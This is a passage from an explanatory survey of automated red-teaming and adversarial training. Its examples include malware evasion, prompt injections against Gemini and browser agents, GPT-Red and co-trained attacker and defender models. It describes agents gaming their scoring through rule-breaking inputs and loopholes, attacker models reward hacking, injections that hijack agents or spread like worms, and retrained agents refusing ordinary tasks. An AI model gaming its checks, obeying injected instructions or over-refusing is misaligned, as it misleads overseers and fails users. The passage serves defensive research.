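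McFadden and colleagues trained a policy that also decides when to submit a program to the detector. It earned a large reward for getting through and lost a point for every edit and every rejected submission. Because almost every submission early in training fails, such a policy can learn never to submit anything. They prevented this by making it submit, without penalty, after every ten steps. They trained the policy against one detector and then used it to attack another that had been trained on different apps, with 20 queries for each piece of malware. It succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time when the two detectors had the same design and used the same features. Across 1,764 pairings, most of them less similar, it succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for random edits.

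The experiment also compared the trained policy with finished programs that had already beaten the practice detector. Those programs beat the real target only 43.3 per cent of the time, a little over half the policy's rate. The policy could try something else after a rejection, which a finished program could not do. A defender who tests a detector only against stored attacks may therefore underestimate an attacker who can adapt.

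These rates probably overstate how much working malware would get through. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each edit would change the features a detector uses, without building and running every altered app. The edits transplanted code from harmless apps, and Scano and colleagues found that attacks of this type often break the app. The comparison between the policy and random editing is more reliable, because both drew on the same set of edits.

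### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can run programs and act on the results. It can write an attack, test it, read the error messages and try again, usually without retraining.

Yuan and colleagues tasked agents based on five small, inexpensive models with running remote-control programs on machines each protected by one of six security products. The agents succeeded in 71 of 90 runs. In three of the 18 combinations of product and program, the product had failed to stop the unaltered program, but the success rate is similar without them (61 of 75). When they replayed the 71 successful programs one to four weeks later, after the products had time to update, 62 still worked.

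The agents relied heavily on published knowledge. Yuan and colleagues gave them a library of known techniques, and without its contents the two best agents fell from 17 and 15 successes in 18 runs to 13 and 9. Feedback helped only when it was detailed. With a single submission to the security product, each of these agents succeeded in 14 runs, and repeated attempts with only a verdict did no better. When the agents could see which check had failed, they succeeded in 17 and 15 runs. These differences are small for 18 runs, but they fit the idea that an attacker learns more from a near miss if it can see what was missing.

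*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that wrote search algorithms for attacking other language models, instead of writing the attacks themselves. The agents started with more than 30 published algorithms and tested each new one with a fixed amount of compute. Their best algorithms beat all the published ones on cases the agents had not seen. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning existing ideas, and agents that started with only one published algorithm did much worse.

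### When the budget ends

A practitioner can limit the number of edits, queries or rounds, or the total compute. The right limit depends on what a real attacker could do, and on the risk that repeated queries attract attention. A success rate means little without the limit used. Scano and colleagues tested an earlier Android attack called AdvDroidZero, which got 65 per cent of apps past one detector with 10 queries each and 84 per cent with 40. A rate that is still rising when the attack reaches its limit mostly reflects where the limit was set.

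An attacker may fail to find a malware variant that evades detection because it stopped searching too early or because no such variant exists. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector may correctly catch every working variant of a given piece of malware, in which case no search can succeed.

### How a learned attacker goes wrong

An attacker may exploit a flaw in the success test. In one *Claudini* experiment, an agent ran out of real improvements after about 95 attempts. It then used longer inputs than the rules allowed, tried one random starting point after another and began each search from its previous best answer. Its score on the practice case improved greatly, but the attack did no better on cases the researchers had held back.

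Held-out cases do not catch every shortcut. Another agent in the same study had to make a model produce a given random text, and it found it could just put that text in the input. This also worked on the held-out cases, which had the same loophole. The weakness appeared only when the researchers tried the method on another task, where it did worse than existing methods after ordinary tuning. A practitioner should therefore also test the attacker on a different kind of task and read some of its successful attacks.

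Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, where they trained one language model to get harmful answers out of another. The attacker often began to write the harmful answer itself, so they added an automatic check that reduced its reward when its message looked like an answer.

Attackers also tend to repeat one technique, because reinforcement learning favours whatever earns rewards early and the attacker may stop exploring. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker's messages became less varied during training, and two recent remedies did not solve the problem. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of edit produced the most successes in three of the four malware collections. Of the 71 successes that Yuan and colleagues recorded, 50 used the same basic technique, although the library they supplied may have steered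 the agents towards it. One technique may be enough for a criminal, but a defender who retrains on many examples of it learns about only one weakness. A practitioner can spot the problem by counting the successful attacks of each type.

Some altered programs get past the detector but no longer work. Anderson and colleagues ran ten of theirs, and only eight worked properly, although every edit was supposed to keep the program working. *MalGEN* (2025) cites an experiment in which a language model wrote 400 malware variants, of which only 211 could be turned into working programs. Revising a program after it is blocked can also break it. In 17 of Yuan and colleagues' 90 runs, the security product stopped an agent's working program, and the agent's next version failed even on a machine without the product.

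Scano and colleagues argue that this problem has inflated success rates in much of the earlier Android research, because many researchers checked only that an altered app could be installed and started. They ran original and altered apps on a real phone and compared which system functions each one used. Of the 50 apps altered by their own method, 46 behaved like the originals, compared with 28 and 8 of 50 for two earlier methods. None of the 50 apps altered by a third earlier method ran until they had repaired the attack software twice. Allowing for broken apps reduces AdvDroidZero's success rate from 84 per cent to about 48 per cent.

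A poorly designed or badly tuned attacker can make a weak target look strong. McFadden and colleagues tested a detector called DRMD, which let through only 25 per cent of the malware altered by the strongest earlier method, even when that method could practise on a closely matched copy of the detector. Their own policy got 90 per cent through with the same edits and number of queries. Anyone who tried only the earlier method would have concluded that DRMD was much safer than the other detectors.

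Comparing the attacker's results with those of random edits, and of no edits at all, takes little effort and helps to catch such mistakes. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the attacker succeeded 24 per cent of the time and random edits 23 per cent. In one of Yuan and colleagues' combinations, the unaltered program got past the security product, but only one of the five agents succeeded, while three failed and one refused the task. A practitioner can also try the attacker on a target with a known weakness, such as the four-word spam filter. If the attacker cannot find a pair of edits that works there, its failure against a better filter is little evidence that the filter is strong.

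## Hardening the defence with the attacks found

A defender who trains an attacker against their own system ends up with a collection of working attacks. The usual next step is adversarial training, which means retraining the system on these attacks.

### The procedure

The defender attacks the current version of the system within the limits of the threat model and saves every successful attack. The defender then needs to check each one and give it the correct label. An altered program that doesn't run is no longer malware, and a detector that learns to flag it may also flag harmless files.

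The right answer for a filter is a single word, such as "spam", but for a language-model agent it is a whole response. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google produced such responses for its Gemini models. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other material the agent will read. For example, when an agent is summarising an inbox, one of the emails might tell it to send the attacker the user's passport number. The agent should summarise the email and ignore the instruction. For each attack that worked, Google added a warning about private data to the model's input and kept the responses in which the attack then failed, using another model to help discard any that still followed the attacker. It then trained Gemini to give the remaining responses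 without the warning.

The new training data must also include ordinary cases, because a system trained only on attacks can get a perfect score by blocking everything. The most useful ordinary cases are those that resemble attacks, such as genuine mail containing the word "free". *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection, mixed clean tasks into the training of its agents. In the version that used reinforcement learning, an agent under attack earned a reward only if it finished the user's task and did not carry out the attacker's, so an agent that stopped work whenever something looked suspicious earned nothing.

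After retraining, the defender has to run a fresh search for attacks on the new version, since replaying the old attacks shows only whether the system has learned to resist those. It also helps to keep some kinds of test case out of training. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini on attacks that misused its email tool and tested it on its calendar tool as well. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, had one AI model repair another model's safety training. The repairing model could check its progress on 338 questions any number of times, but it was scored on another 337 only after it had chosen its final version.

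### The spam filter after retraining

The best attack on the four-word spam filter misspelled "free" and added "meeting", which lowered the spam's score from 3.5 to 0.3. Suppose the email provider retrains the filter on messages like this one. The misspelled words get the same weights as the originals, +2 for "free" and +1.5 for "winner". Spam now often contains "meeting" and "thanks", so these words are weaker evidence of legitimate mail. The weight of "meeting" shrinks from −1.2 to −0.3, and the weight of "thanks" from −0.8 to −0.2. The filter still blocks any message that scores above 1.

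| Message | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Spam with "free" misspelled and "meeting" added | 0.3, delivered | 3.2, blocked |
| Spam with all four edits | −2.0, delivered | 3.0, blocked |
| Genuine mail with "free", "meeting" and "thanks" | 0, delivered | 1.5, blocked |

The filter now blocks the old attack by a wide margin, but it also blocks a colleague's message that reads, "Thanks for coming to the meeting. Are you free on Friday?" The provider could raise the threshold to 1.5 to let this message through. The original filter blocked spam that contains "winner" and none of the other listed words, but the new threshold would let that spam through too. Both messages score 1.5, so no threshold can separate them with these weights.

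The spammer can still evade the retrained filter, which recognises only the misspellings in its training data and so gives a new misspelling of "free" a weight of zero. If the spammer also adds "meeting" and "thanks", the message scores exactly 1.0, and a filter with a threshold of 1 delivers it. The attack now takes three edits instead of two.

### Robustness and false positives

Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, explains the trade-off with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Snow is a useful clue if most of the wolves in the training pictures are standing in it, but an attacker can fool the classifier by adding a snow-like pattern to a picture of a husky. Training the classifier to ignore snow prevents this trick but makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. The word "meeting" is a similar clue for a spam filter,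 because it is more common in legitimate mail but a spammer can easily add it.

A hardened detector may also miss more ordinary attacks. Hoffman's example is a system that looks for malware communicating with its operators. Training it on disguised traffic can make it worse at spotting undisguised traffic. Suppose such a detector catches 99 per cent of ordinary malware and 20 per cent of disguised malware, and hardening changes these figures to 95 and 80 per cent. The hardened version catches more malware overall only if more than about 6 per cent of all malware is disguised. That share can change, because criminals have more reason to disguise their malware when the detector is easy to fool.

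Any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything, so a fair comparison holds the false positive rate constant. Researchers often set it at 1 per cent, which is high for a system in daily use. On a network that looks up a million harmless domain names a day, that rate would cause 10,000 false alarms.

Careful design can reduce the number of harmless requests that a hardened system refuses. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a layer of protection added to the company's language models. Human testers spent thousands of hours looking for an attack that would make a prototype answer every kind of forbidden question. They found none, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38 per cent and was about as robust, though Anthropic compared robustness using synthetic tests.

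He et al. measured both sides of the trade-off on two small language models acting as agents. They retrained each model on prompt injections from two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, using either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy recorded correct actions, or reinforcement learning. They then counted how many of 97 ordinary tasks each agent completed and attacked it on 40 tasks with three methods it had not seen in training. The last column gives the success rate of the most effective of the three.

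| Model | Source of attacks | Retraining | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (61.9% before retraining) | RL-Hammer | Reinforcement | 54.6% | 27.5% |
| | RL-Hammer | Supervised | 49.5% | 15.0% |
| | PISmith | Reinforcement | 60.8% | 47.5% |
| | PISmith | Supervised | 53.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B (40.2% before retraining) | RL-Hammer | Reinforcement | 29.9% | 25.0% |
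| | RL-Hammer | Supervised | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| | PISmith | Reinforcement | 25.8% | 27.5% |
| | PISmith | Supervised | 16.5% | 20.0% |

In all four comparisons, supervised fine-tuning produced a more robust but less useful agent than reinforcement learning did. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-8B could complete fewer than half of the ordinary tasks it had been able to complete before. He et al. suspect that agents trained this way learn to refuse or stop whenever harmless material contains something phrased as a command.

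### DeepDGA

An early test of adversarial training in security involved malicious domain names. Malware often has to contact its operator for instructions, and defenders would quickly block a fixed address. Many kinds of malware therefore contain a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which can produce hundreds to tens of thousands of names a day from a starting number that the operator also knows. The operator needs to register only one of these names, while the defender has to deal with all of them. Most of the names look random, so they are fairly easy to detect.

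Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, built a generator of more plausible names to improve a detector. They trained a neural network on the names of a million popular websites to compress a name into a short list of numbers and roughly reconstruct it, then split the network in two. The half that reconstructed names became the generator, which turned random numbers into new names, and the half that compressed them became a detector. In each round, the detector learned to tell generated names from real ones, and the generator then learned to produce names that the detector would classify as real. The detector also kept training on names from earlier rounds, which stopped the generator from returning to earlier tricks or producing the same few names.

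After three rounds the names, such as "laner" and "thellehm", had stopped getting harder to detect. The researchers tested them on a separate detector, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used features chosen by people, such as a name's length and its ratio of vowels to consonants. Even with DeepDGA's names among its training examples, it caught 48 per cent of them, compared with 85 to 100 per cent of the names from ten existing algorithms.

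To find out whether the generated names could harden the random forest, Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar trained it on nine of the ten existing algorithms and tested it on the tenth, with and without 10,000 DeepDGA names in the training data. They did this for each algorithm in turn, always at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Detection rose by four percentage points for three of the four algorithms that had been hardest to detect, for example from 67 to 71 per cent for one called pykspa. It rose by one point for another algorithm, stayed the same for four and fell by two and three points for the remaining two. The ten rates average 82.2 per cent before hardening and 83.0 per cent after it. (The paper gives averages of 68 and 70 per cent, which do not match its own figures for the individual algorithms.)

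This gain is small, but it came on algorithms that the detector had never seen, which is where a defender most needs improvement. False positives are a particular danger with this method because the generator imitates real domain names, so a detector that learns to flag its output may start to flag real names too. The researchers adjusted the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1 per cent, so any such damage would appear as missed malicious names. Other attackers may not need a neural network to evade these detectors. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes CharBot, a later program designed to evade them by changing two random characters in a real domain name.

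### Trained attackers at Google and OpenAI

AI companies now run automated attacks on their own products, largely because agents read a lot of material that strangers can write. Google used three kinds of attack to harden Gemini 2.5. The most effective was TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt injection and keeps the most promising versions. Google then had a model write thousands more injections for the training data, using the successful ones as examples.

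Shi and colleagues took a large set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 and replayed them on Gemini 2.5. The success rate was 92 per cent on the old model and 18 per cent on the new one. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded 42 per cent of the time, averaged over the three kinds of attack and two tools, compared with 89 per cent for the same methods on Gemini 2.0. Attacks that add random text to an injection almost stopped working, but TAP still succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time with the calendar tool. Gemini 2.5's greater general capability may be part of the problem, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

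Google reports no noticeable loss of general ability from the retraining, so the heavy losses in He and colleagues' small models are not inevitable. Google also found that a warning placed after the retrieved material, telling the model not to reveal private information, did more than the retraining against TAP, the strongest attack. The warning reduced TAP's success rate with the calendar tool from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. On Gemini 2.0, which had no such retraining, the same warning had held the rate to 10.8 per cent. The drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information, for instance with someone they trust.

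OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar programme for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. Before settling on an attack, the model can try it in a simulator and see both the browser agent's reasoning and its actions. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers. In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

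OpenAI responded to a new class of attacks by retraining the browser agent and strengthening the safeguards around it. The attacks its programme finds can also lead to changes in the agent's instructions and the monitoring. The announcement gives no success rates before or after the update, so readers cannot judge how much the update helped. OpenAI says prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

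OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) gives more detailed figures for a stronger attacker, which the company does not release. GPT-Red found successful attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The best version of that model failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and tests found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

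The impressive 0.05 per cent figure measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training examples. The same account reports a weaker result against an attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, which inserted text resembling the target model's own reasoning. This attack worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says only that the rate for the new model is "below 10%". The company also says it kept finding new threats as it trained the attacker for longer.

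Anthropic announced a comparable system, Anvil, in November 2026. According to Skye and Eam, it uses the company's Claude models to search for ways past their own safeguards and design better ones. That month, OpenAI said researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use its models to attack its systems.

### Overfitting to the training attack

A defence overfits when it learns to resist the attacks in its training data without becoming much safer against others. The spam filter did this when it learned particular misspellings. One sign is that fresh attacks succeed much more often than replayed ones, as they did against Gemini 2.5, where the averages were 42 and 18 per cent. Those averages come from different sets of tests, so the gap is only a rough measure. Shi and colleagues nevertheless say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only replayed attacks.

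Another sign is a larger improvement on cases that resemble the training data than on cases that do not. After retraining, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8 to 53.6 per cent with Gemini's email tool, which was part of the training, but only from 100 to 94.6 per cent with the calendar tool, which was not. The success rates of the other two kinds of attack fell at least as much with the calendar tool as with email, so the retraining carried over to some extent.

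Collecting more attacks may not help if they are all alike. In He and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282. After reinforcement learning, however, attacks succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time against the agent trained on PISmith's collection, compared with 27.5 per cent for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

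*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that this is a difference of 19 tasks against 11 out of 40, and that the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. PISmith's collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons, but the difference in all three was only one or two tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence that a larger collection makes a defence worse, and better evidence that thousands of extra attacks can fail to make it noticeably stronger.

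He and colleagues blame the tendency of trained attackers to repeat one technique, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. Both attackers had incentives to vary their attacks, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, has a language model describe how each successful attack works and condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of techniques. The attacker then receives an additional reward:

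$$r = \Phi\,(1 - \mathrm{ES})$$

Φ (phi) is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. ES, the explainability score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully the techniques already in the dictionary explain the attack. A reworded copy of an old attack scores close to zero, as does a novel attack that fails.

The same score can measure how well a collection prepares a defender for attacks from elsewhere. On a family of attacks that none of the three attackers had seen, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. These scores depend on a language model's judgement, but the hardened agents also performed well against persistent attackers, who could revise an injection about 250 times and succeeded on at most 10 per cent of the 40 tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before. PIPETTE also changed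 how the agents were retrained, so more varied attacks account for only part of the improvement.

### Repairs other than retraining

Retraining makes most sense when a weakness has no single identifiable cause. If it has one, fixing that cause is usually better. The email provider could run a spelling corrector before the filter and keep the original weights. Spam with all four edits would then score 1.5 and be blocked, while the genuine meeting message would still score 0 and get through. The corrector would also handle any new misspellings it recognised. Hoffman adds that retraining can change how a system responds to other inputs in ways that are hard to predict, which is less of a problem with an ordinary software patch.

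A separate detector is useful when the defender cannot retrain the main system quickly, or when retraining would damage ordinary work too much. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic added to Claude. After each response, the model briefly assesses whether the conversation is potentially harmful and how urgently a person should review it. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, these assessments flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These figures exclude misuse that the stronger classifier missed. The assessments also help decide what people review, and a false positive that only takes up a reviewer's time does less harm than one that blocks a customer.

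Attackers can evade detectors too. Google tested a filter that rejects text with improbable sequences of words. With the threshold set for 1 per cent false positives, the best attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, because attacks written in natural language do not look improbable. Adding detectors also increases false positives. Five independent detectors that each flag 1 per cent of harmless cases together flag nearly 5 per cent.

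Limiting queries helps against attackers who need many attempts to learn what works. A limit of 50 messages per sender would seriously hinder a spammer who needs about 1,000 tests to work backwards through the possible edits. It would rarely affect ordinary users, who have no reason to send hundreds of near-identical messages. But the filter's weakness remains, and the spammer can open more accounts or practise on a substitute filter. A query limit is therefore most useful as a temporary measure while the defender fixes the weakness.

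The defender can also remove the function that the attacker wants to misuse. An agent that cannot send email cannot forward private messages by email, even if an injection succeeds. This may be a better defence than training against the injections described in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In simulations, GPT-Red found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, which could let the injections spread like a computer worm. OpenAI plans to train future models not to copy them, while outside commentators advise companies to limit which agents can write or send anything. Such a limit works even if the agent fails to recognise the attack, and an agent that only has to read and summarise loses little under it.

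Many agents are useful because they can act, so removing a function may make them much less useful, but developers can restrict it instead. OpenAI's browser agent is designed to ask the user before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and OpenAI advises people to keep it logged out of accounts it does not need. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price the system allowed. A minimum price based on what each item cost would have limited the loss without retraining.

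## Training attacker and defender against each other

Unlike a defender who retrains on a fixed set of attacks, an attacker and defender who train against each other both face an opponent that keeps changing. The attacker practises against a defence that is about to change, and the defender learns to stop attacks that the attacker is about to abandon. Both sides can adapt for a long time without either improving, even in a very small game.

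### The two-door game

A building has two doors, and the defender can watch only one. The attacker gains 3 by entering through door A or 1 by entering through door B, but nothing if the chosen door is watched. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Attacker's gain | Defender watches A | Defender watches B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries A | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker tries B | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the defender starts at A. The attacker's best response is to use B, for a gain of 1. The defender's best response is then to move to B, so the attacker switches to A for a gain of 3, and the defender moves back to A. Two learners that always train against the opponent's latest strategy can repeat this cycle forever.

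The defender can escape the circle by choosing a door at random. If the defender watches A with probability p, the attacker gains 3(1 − p) on average by trying A and p by trying B. The attacker will pick the larger of the two, so the defender should make the larger one as small as possible, which means making them equal:

$$3(1-p) = p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The defender therefore watches A three times in four, and either door gives the attacker 0.75 on average. The attacker has to be unpredictable too. If the attacker tries A with probability q, the defender loses 1 − q on average by watching A and 3q by watching B. Both losses equal 0.75 when q is 1/4. The attacker tries the more valuable door only one time in four because the defender is usually watching it. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and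 the game is worth 0.75 to the attacker.

The exploitability of a fixed strategy is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it, beyond the value of the game. For the defender this is

$$\max\{3(1-p),\; p\} - 0.75$$

Exploitability is zero at the equilibrium, 0.25 for a defender who always watches door A, and 2.25 for one who always watches door B. Tossing a coin to choose a door gives 0.75, so a defender who randomises badly can be more exploitable than one who is completely predictable. Cycling between the doors is no better than tossing a coin, since the defender still spends half the time at each.

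Training against past opponents as well as the latest one helps stop the two sides from going in circles. Suppose the defender keeps a pool of every past attacker, and half of them used each door. The defender would lose 0.5 on average by watching A and 1.5 by watching B, so it watches A until the attackers at B outnumber those at A by more than three to one. The attacker likewise tries A unless more than three quarters of past defenders watched it. As the pools grow, each new opponent changes them less, and the proportions choosing each door approach the equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge in this way. The latest defender still watches a single door, so the defender has to keep drawing at random from the whole pool of its past strategies to get the equilibrium's protection.

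*Defending via strategic ML selection* (Farchi, Shehory and Barash, 2019) applies the same reasoning to poisoned training data. In its example, the data has two pairs of columns, x and 2x, and y and 2y, and the columns in each pair carry the same information. The learner uses one column from each pair, and the attacker corrupts one from each pair. A learner that always uses the same two columns can lose both, while one that chooses at random loses one on average, whatever the attacker does. Choosing at random need not reduce accuracy much. In an experiment without an attacker, a classifier of clothing pictures that used one random pixel from each of 250 to 300 groups was right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent when it used all 784 pixels.

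### Co-training two language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacking and a defending language model together with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. The model that is learning makes several attempts at the same task, and another language model gives each attempt a reward r between 0 and 1. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

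$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

The researchers first trained the attacker alone against a frozen model, then trained the attacker and defender in alternating turns of ten steps each. In the attacker's turn, they froze the defender and gave the attacker a score s for how fully the defender's reply met a harmful request. The attacker earned a separate reward for writing a coherent message that kept to the request and the assigned strategy. In the defender's turn, they froze the attacker and gave the defender a reward of 1 − s. To stop the defender from refusing everything, they also rewarded it for helpful answers to harmless requests. They gave the defender no reward if it answered an English request with more than 30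 per cent of its letters in a non-Latin script, because switching language was an easy way to exploit the scoring.

The attacker needed its head start because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. When both models started from scratch, the defender soon dominated, and nearly every attack failed, so the attacker could learn little from comparing its attempts. In three runs without the head start, attacks from one test collection succeeded 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 22 per cent in three runs with it. Results without the head start varied widely between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

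*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes AdvGame, an earlier method that also trains a separate attacker and defender but learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs. The table shows results for the same small defender, Qwen2.5-7B, trained with each method. The four middle columns show how often attacks from four test collections succeeded. The last column shows how often the defender answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

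| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% |
| GRPO, smaller attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, larger attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% |

The defender trained against the larger attacker was more robust, but it refused 11 per cent of these harmless requests, up from less than 1 per cent before training. AdvGame's defender was at least as robust as both GRPO defenders on all four collections of attacks, and it answered more of these harmless requests than the GRPO defender trained against the larger attacker. On a different collection of harmless requests, though, it answered only 81 per cent, compared with 94 to 96 per cent for the GRPO defenders. Co-training with GRPO hardly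 affected general knowledge and reasoning.

GRPO produced its smallest proportional improvement on the DAN prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is because their attacker settled on a narrow range of approaches, so the defender trained on little else. They suggest adding varied attacks from outside sources and training against a pool of different defenders, which is the remedy from the two-door game.

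These test collections use fixed prompts that do not adapt to the defender, but *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* also reports results for attacks that do. AdvGame training reduced the success rates of two methods that write readable messages against the Qwen model, from 45 to 7 per cent and from 49 to 10 per cent. The success rate of a method that uses the model's gradient fell only from 62 to 25 per cent. AdvGame concentrates on readable attacks, so its defender is strongest against attacks like those it faced in training.

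### Learning to defend a network

In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) train an attacker and a defender against each other in a simulated network of four computers. One computer belongs to the attacker, who wins by taking over the computer that holds the defender's data. In each round, the attacker either scans a computer or adds a point to one of four kinds of attack on it, and takes it over once an attack has more points than the matching defence. The defender adds a point either to one of a computer's defences or to its ability to detect attacks. Each detection point adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a failed attack is detected, and the defender wins if it is.

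Each side learned a mostly predictable strategy when its opponent's strategy was fixed. When both sides learned, their strategies became random, as in the two-door game. In two scenarios with strong initial defences, the attacker's win rate settled after about 1,000 rounds of training. In a third, where every computer was weakly defended, the win rate swung back and forth by growing amounts. Hammar and Stadler used a pool of past opponents in this training, so a pool does not guarantee stability. The convergence proof assumes that each side finds an exact best response to the whole pool, but a neural network finds only an approximate response to a sample of it.

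*Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) examines whether a defender should train against one kind of attacker or several. The experiments simulated a network of 50 computers. A ransomware attacker wins by controlling 80 per cent of them, while a spy seeks the data on one valuable machine. The defender's tools catch 60 per cent of attacks and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless activity. One defender trained only against ransomware and another only against spies. Two more faced an attacker chosen at random in each game. One of these used a single strategy network, and the other used a manager that switched between two specialised networks.

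The two defenders trained against both attackers did best on average, although they had faced each one only about half as often as the defenders trained against a single attacker. Their average win rates were still only 17.3 and 17.6 per cent. No defender won more than 31 per cent of games against ransomware or 4.6 per cent against spies. These figures support the claim that training against several types of attacker helps, but not the study's description of the resulting defender as robust.

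An earlier study, *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024), found that training a defender against the best-informed attacker can make it perform worse. A pessimistic defender trained against a ransomware attacker that could see everything the defender saw, and an optimistic one trained against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours. In 500 test games in each setting, the optimistic defender did better on average, though each did relatively better in the setting it had trained for. Training the pessimistic defender for longer made it worse. It had learned to limit its losses instead of looking for a way to win. It used 42 per cent of its actions to restore computers to a clean state, the most heavily penalised action, compared with 33 per cent for the optimistic defender.

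In the equilibrium argument, preparing for the worst secures the best guaranteed result only if the defender finds the best possible strategy. The pessimistic defender probably never did, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the argument. An attacker that wins too easily may give a defender too little to learn from, as happened to the attacker facing an overwhelming defender in the language-model experiment.

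Two studies from 2026 use language models for part of the work. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) uses them to turn the logs of automated break-in tests into a map of the routes an attacker could take. A game-theoretic calculation then uses the map to guide attacker and defender. Experts can take hours or days to draw such a map, but the models' maps sometimes contain loops, which the calculation does not allow.

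In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents wrote and revised programs to attack and defend two simulated robots, a car on a 60-metre route and a humanoid walking three metres. In each of eight generations, one defender faced five attackers. By the fifth and sixth generations, the humanoid's attackers had begun to target the new defence itself. A defence adds to the attack surface if the other side can disable or mislead it. Each robot had only one run, so the experiment cannot show which side usually has the advantage.

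### What happens when one side stops learning

Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, tested fixed and learning attackers against fixed and learning defenders. The target was an image classifier that returned only a label for each image. The attacker had up to 5,000 queries to make the classifier mislabel a picture by changing it only slightly. The defender compared each query with earlier suspicious ones. When it judged a query to be part of an attack, it returned the classifier's second choice of label instead of its first.

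A learning attacker could adjust its search and, when necessary, transform its queries to make them look unrelated. A learning defender could adjust how similar a query had to be to count as suspicious. The table gives success rates over 100 test cases for two search methods, HSJA and BAGS. HSJA estimates a gradient from the verdicts, while BAGS uses guided random changes.

| Attacker | Defender | HSJA | BAGS |
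|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 100% | 5% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 7% | 0% |
| Learning | Fixed | 85% | 93% |
| Fixed | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 2% | 30% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning, best run for the attacker | 23% | 5% |
| Learning | Learning, best run for the defender | 1% | 0% |

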